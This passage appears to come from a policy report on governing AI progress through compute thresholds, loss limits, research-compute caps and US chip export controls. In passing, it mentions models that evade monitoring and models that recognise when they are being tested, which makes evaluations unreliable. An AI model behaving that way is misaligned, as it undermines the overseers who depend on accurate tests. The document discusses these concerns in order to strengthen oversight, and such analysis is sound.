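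Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could easily build a shared test set. They worry more that companies would have a strong incentive to keep looking for better algorithms during a limit, even if they couldn't yet use them in a larger model. If efficiency triples each year, companies would have a ninefold unused gain after a two-year limit. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could use the whole gain at once.

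Larsen and colleagues also think further training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and could develop into a broader standard. But they would like it much more if it also limited progress in pretraining algorithms.

### Capability tests

Kaplan wants companies to track, alongside loss, how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would include gains from reinforcement learning and wouldn't depend on how the developer achieved them. The EU already allows this in part, since the Commission can regulate a model for its capabilities even if its operation count is low.

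The drawback of testing is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then the company may already be using it internally. Tests can also miss abilities that testers don't know how to bring out. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make the results less reliable just as regulators came to depend on them. Compute and loss have an advantage here because neither depends on how a model behaves during a test.

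### Limits on research compute

Thresholds and loss limits apply to the models that research produces. Another approach is to limit the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. But each experiment may use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in which case no compute threshold would cover it.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits have to cover AI research for this reason, and prefers compute caps to limits on loss. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, gives a rough idea of the effect. If a cap halves the compute for experiments but leaves the amount of human and AI labour unchanged:

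**0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73**

Software progress slows by 27%. If nearly all the labour comes from AI agents, and the cap halves the compute for running them too, progress slows by half:

**0.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 0.5**

So a cap on research compute has more effect as research becomes more automated, while a threshold on training compute has less.

The effect of efficiency gains depends on how a rule measures compute. Under a cap on chip-hours, a company that improves utilisation by 25% can do 25% more research. A cap on operations would prevent that, but better algorithms could still reduce the computation each experiment needs. Regulators would have to tighten either kind of cap over time to keep research from speeding up.

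A cap would also be harder to check than a training threshold. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but a coding agent working on a company's next model looks much like one working for a customer. Inspectors would need to know both how many chips there were and what they were doing. Anthropic has proposed reporting how companies divide their compute between uses, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

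Stopping the research also wouldn't remove the chips. Larsen and colleagues note that a company could later move its compute back to research, causing a sudden burst of progress. They consider this a common problem with proposals to slow AI down. They also discuss delaying the use of new models, which would leave companies with stronger models waiting for release.

### Limits on the pace of progress

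Lawmakers could also limit how fast capabilities grow. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the principles for legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

In Congress, the main example is the SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Transformer, an AI policy news outlet, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

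A limit on the pace of progress would in principle cover progress from any source, whether a kernel, a data set or a new algorithm, but it needs an agreed way to measure that pace. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 or 1.4, depending on whether it included other developers' models. If the legal limit were 1.5, that choice would decide whether the company had broken the law.

Transformer also reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Over 18 months, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls about fivefold if efficiency triples each year, and 32-fold if it grows tenfold each year.

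## What the gains mean for controls on chips

Governments can also control chips by restricting who may buy them or rent time on them, as the United States does with export controls. An international agreement on AI could do so by having inspectors count or monitor each country's chips. Either way, officials have to judge what someone could do with a given set of chips, which automated research keeps changing.

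### American rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules for AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has governed sales to China since January. The bureau considers licences case by case for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, and presumes that it will refuse anything more powerful. Exporters have to show that American customers won't face delays, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

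A Chinese company can't avoid these rules by taking delivery abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Until recently, though, the company could rent the same chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that selling computing power remotely wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China,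 Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure described below. Linked data centres count as one. Providers already above this threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

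The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Congress may soon tighten the rules. In July lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, a step that China condemned (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. The bills would ban sales of chips like the B200 to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track the location or inventory of exported chips, and restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

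### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip supports several levels of precision, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives. Many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so both precisions give the same TPP.

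Here is the calculation for two NVIDIA chips, using 16-bit numbers:

**A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992**

**H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368**

In 2022 the limit for China was a TPP of 4,800, combined with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The A100 exceeded both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on data exchange and added performance density as a criterion, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

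Without a density limit, a company could sell two small chips instead of one large one. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.0. Cutting it in half would give two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each, well under the 4,800 limit, but their density would still be 6.0. The 2023 rule restricted any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so it would have covered both halves.

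Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after these changes, and its density of about 2.9 was below the notification level too.

### What an arithmetic limit misses

The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but twice its memory bandwidth. This table uses the manufacturers' specifications and the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters. The last column is the fastest that one chip could write text for one user:

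| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 29 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 57 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | 86 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 114 |

The H100 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, so it is much better for pretraining. But the H20 generates text faster, which matters for reinforcement learning and for running research agents. Under a limit on TPP alone, the H20 counts as the weakest chip in the table.

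In April 2025 American officials told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. They began granting licences that August. The January 2026 rule offered case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP (a measure of arithmetic speed) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X falls just below the TPP limit.

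The new remote-access threshold is based only on total processing performance (TPP). It is set at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or the same number of H200s, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

### More work from the same chips

Better kernels, compilers and communication let a chip do more work without changing any of these specifications. A laboratory can confirm a chip's TPP before export, but the same chip may do a third more work a year later.

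Suppose an agreement allows a country to perform 3 × 10²⁵ training operations every 100 days, and inspectors enforce it by counting chips. The country has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second:

**at 30% utilisation: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵**

**at 40% utilisation: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵**

Better software takes the country over the limit without any new chips. The gain is equivalent to adding about 3,300 chips at the old utilisation.

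Inspectors could allow for this by assuming 100% utilisation, the maximum possible. At that rate, about 3,500 chips would reach the limit in 100 days, so a cap of 3,500 would hold however much kernels improved. Inspectors would also have to assume the lowest precision that developers might use, since lower precision allows more operations per second. The cap would be stricter than necessary for a country that ran its chips at 30% utilisation.

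Training algorithms and data have no known ceiling of this kind. The remote-access rule lets a company rent up to 750 chips without a licence, assuming a round figure of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second for each chip. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. If training becomes three times as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in just over four months. A fixed limit on rented chips therefore becomes looser every year, even if every data-centre operator complies.

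Communication software can also make up for a restricted part of the hardware. NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for China, met the 2022 limits because it exchanged data with other chips at less than half the H100's speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. It devoted 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication and scheduled most exchanges to happen during calculations. This took up some of each chip's arithmetic capacity but greatly reduced the effect of the slower links. The United States had already restricted the H800 by the time DeepSeek released the model in December 2024.

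### New hardware is easier to control

Gains in memory and interconnect design could make today's measures out of date. Ma and Patterson's proposed flash memory, for example, would offer about ten times the capacity of current high-bandwidth memory at a similar read speed. A chip that used it might serve much larger models without a higher TPP or memory bandwidth. The January rule requires exporters to report a chip's memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit either. The bureau could add such limits, though it took more than two years to add a general limit on memory bandwidth after NVIDIA designed the H20.

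Regulators usually have time to respond because new hardware has to be made in a factory. In the earlier example, a chip took 13 months to reach a data centre after its designers sent it to be made. Few companies can make advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory, so governments can control both at a small number of sites. American rules already require factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule gives factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based.

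However, faster chip design helps manufacturers adapt to the rules. If AI cuts design time from 18 months to nine, a company can get a chip just below a new limit into data centres in about 22 months instead of 31. The January rule partly prevents this. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, and it limits China's total TPP of a given chip to half of what American customers have received. A new chip designed only for China would fail both tests.

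Better layouts and circuits are also easier to detect than better software. If a new layout makes a chip faster, the chip's total processing performance (TPP) rises, and a laboratory can measure the difference. The owner of a new training algorithm can copy it to any data centre without changing anything an inspector could count.

### Watching what chips do

Inspectors have to find chips before they can count them. Faisal reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips into China. NVIDIA now requires some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors for government audits. Location tracking could reveal that a chip was missing, but not what it was computing.

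Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to get evidence of the work chips have done, instead of relying on assumptions about utilisation. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the parameters they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the copies from a sample of chips matched those records. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

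More efficient training would make this kind of inspection harder. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 10% of a country's chips, and examining any one of them would expose it. Inspectors need to check 29 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding one:

**1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95**

If better algorithms let the developer do the same training in the same time on a third as many chips, inspectors have to check 89. That is still manageable, but small experiments use far fewer chips and could be much harder to find.

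### Do efficient Chinese models weaken the controls?

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That cost excluded earlier research and experiments. Even so, when R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed. They reasoned that a shortage of chips should matter less if developers need fewer chips each year.

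Results from 2026 also show how much software can improve a model's performance. On the benchmark for agents that train small models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did worse than OpenAI's Codex when it ran in an ordinary coding agent, but better when TrainExplorer organised its experiments. This is only one narrow test, and it didn't include OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that companies use such savings to build better models, not to buy fewer chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If one company has ten times as many chips as another and both become three times as efficient, the first still has ten times as much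 effective compute.

Chinese developers have said much the same. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because its training had used fewer operations, and that the company planned to use more in future. Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Chinese companies also seek to rent chips in foreign data centres, which they would have little reason to do if software could fully replace the chips.

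These two views partly concern different goals, which correspond to the access and performance effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish. Controls can't block access to a fixed capability for long, but they can still help the company with more chips stay ahead.

Automated research could make the shortage of chips more important, because AI researchers need chips too. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's research compute but equally good human staff. Greenblatt's formula gives its rate of software progress relative to the rival's:

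**humans do the research: 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35**

**AI agents do nearly all of it: 0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1**

The company makes progress about a third as fast as its rival with human researchers, but only a tenth as fast with AI researchers, because it can then run only a tenth as many agents, as well as a tenth as many experiments.

The formula leaves out copying, which could close much of the gap. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 got the Muon optimiser from a public contest without paying for the research that produced it. If American companies keep their best methods secret, their rivals will have to rediscover more of them with fewer chips.
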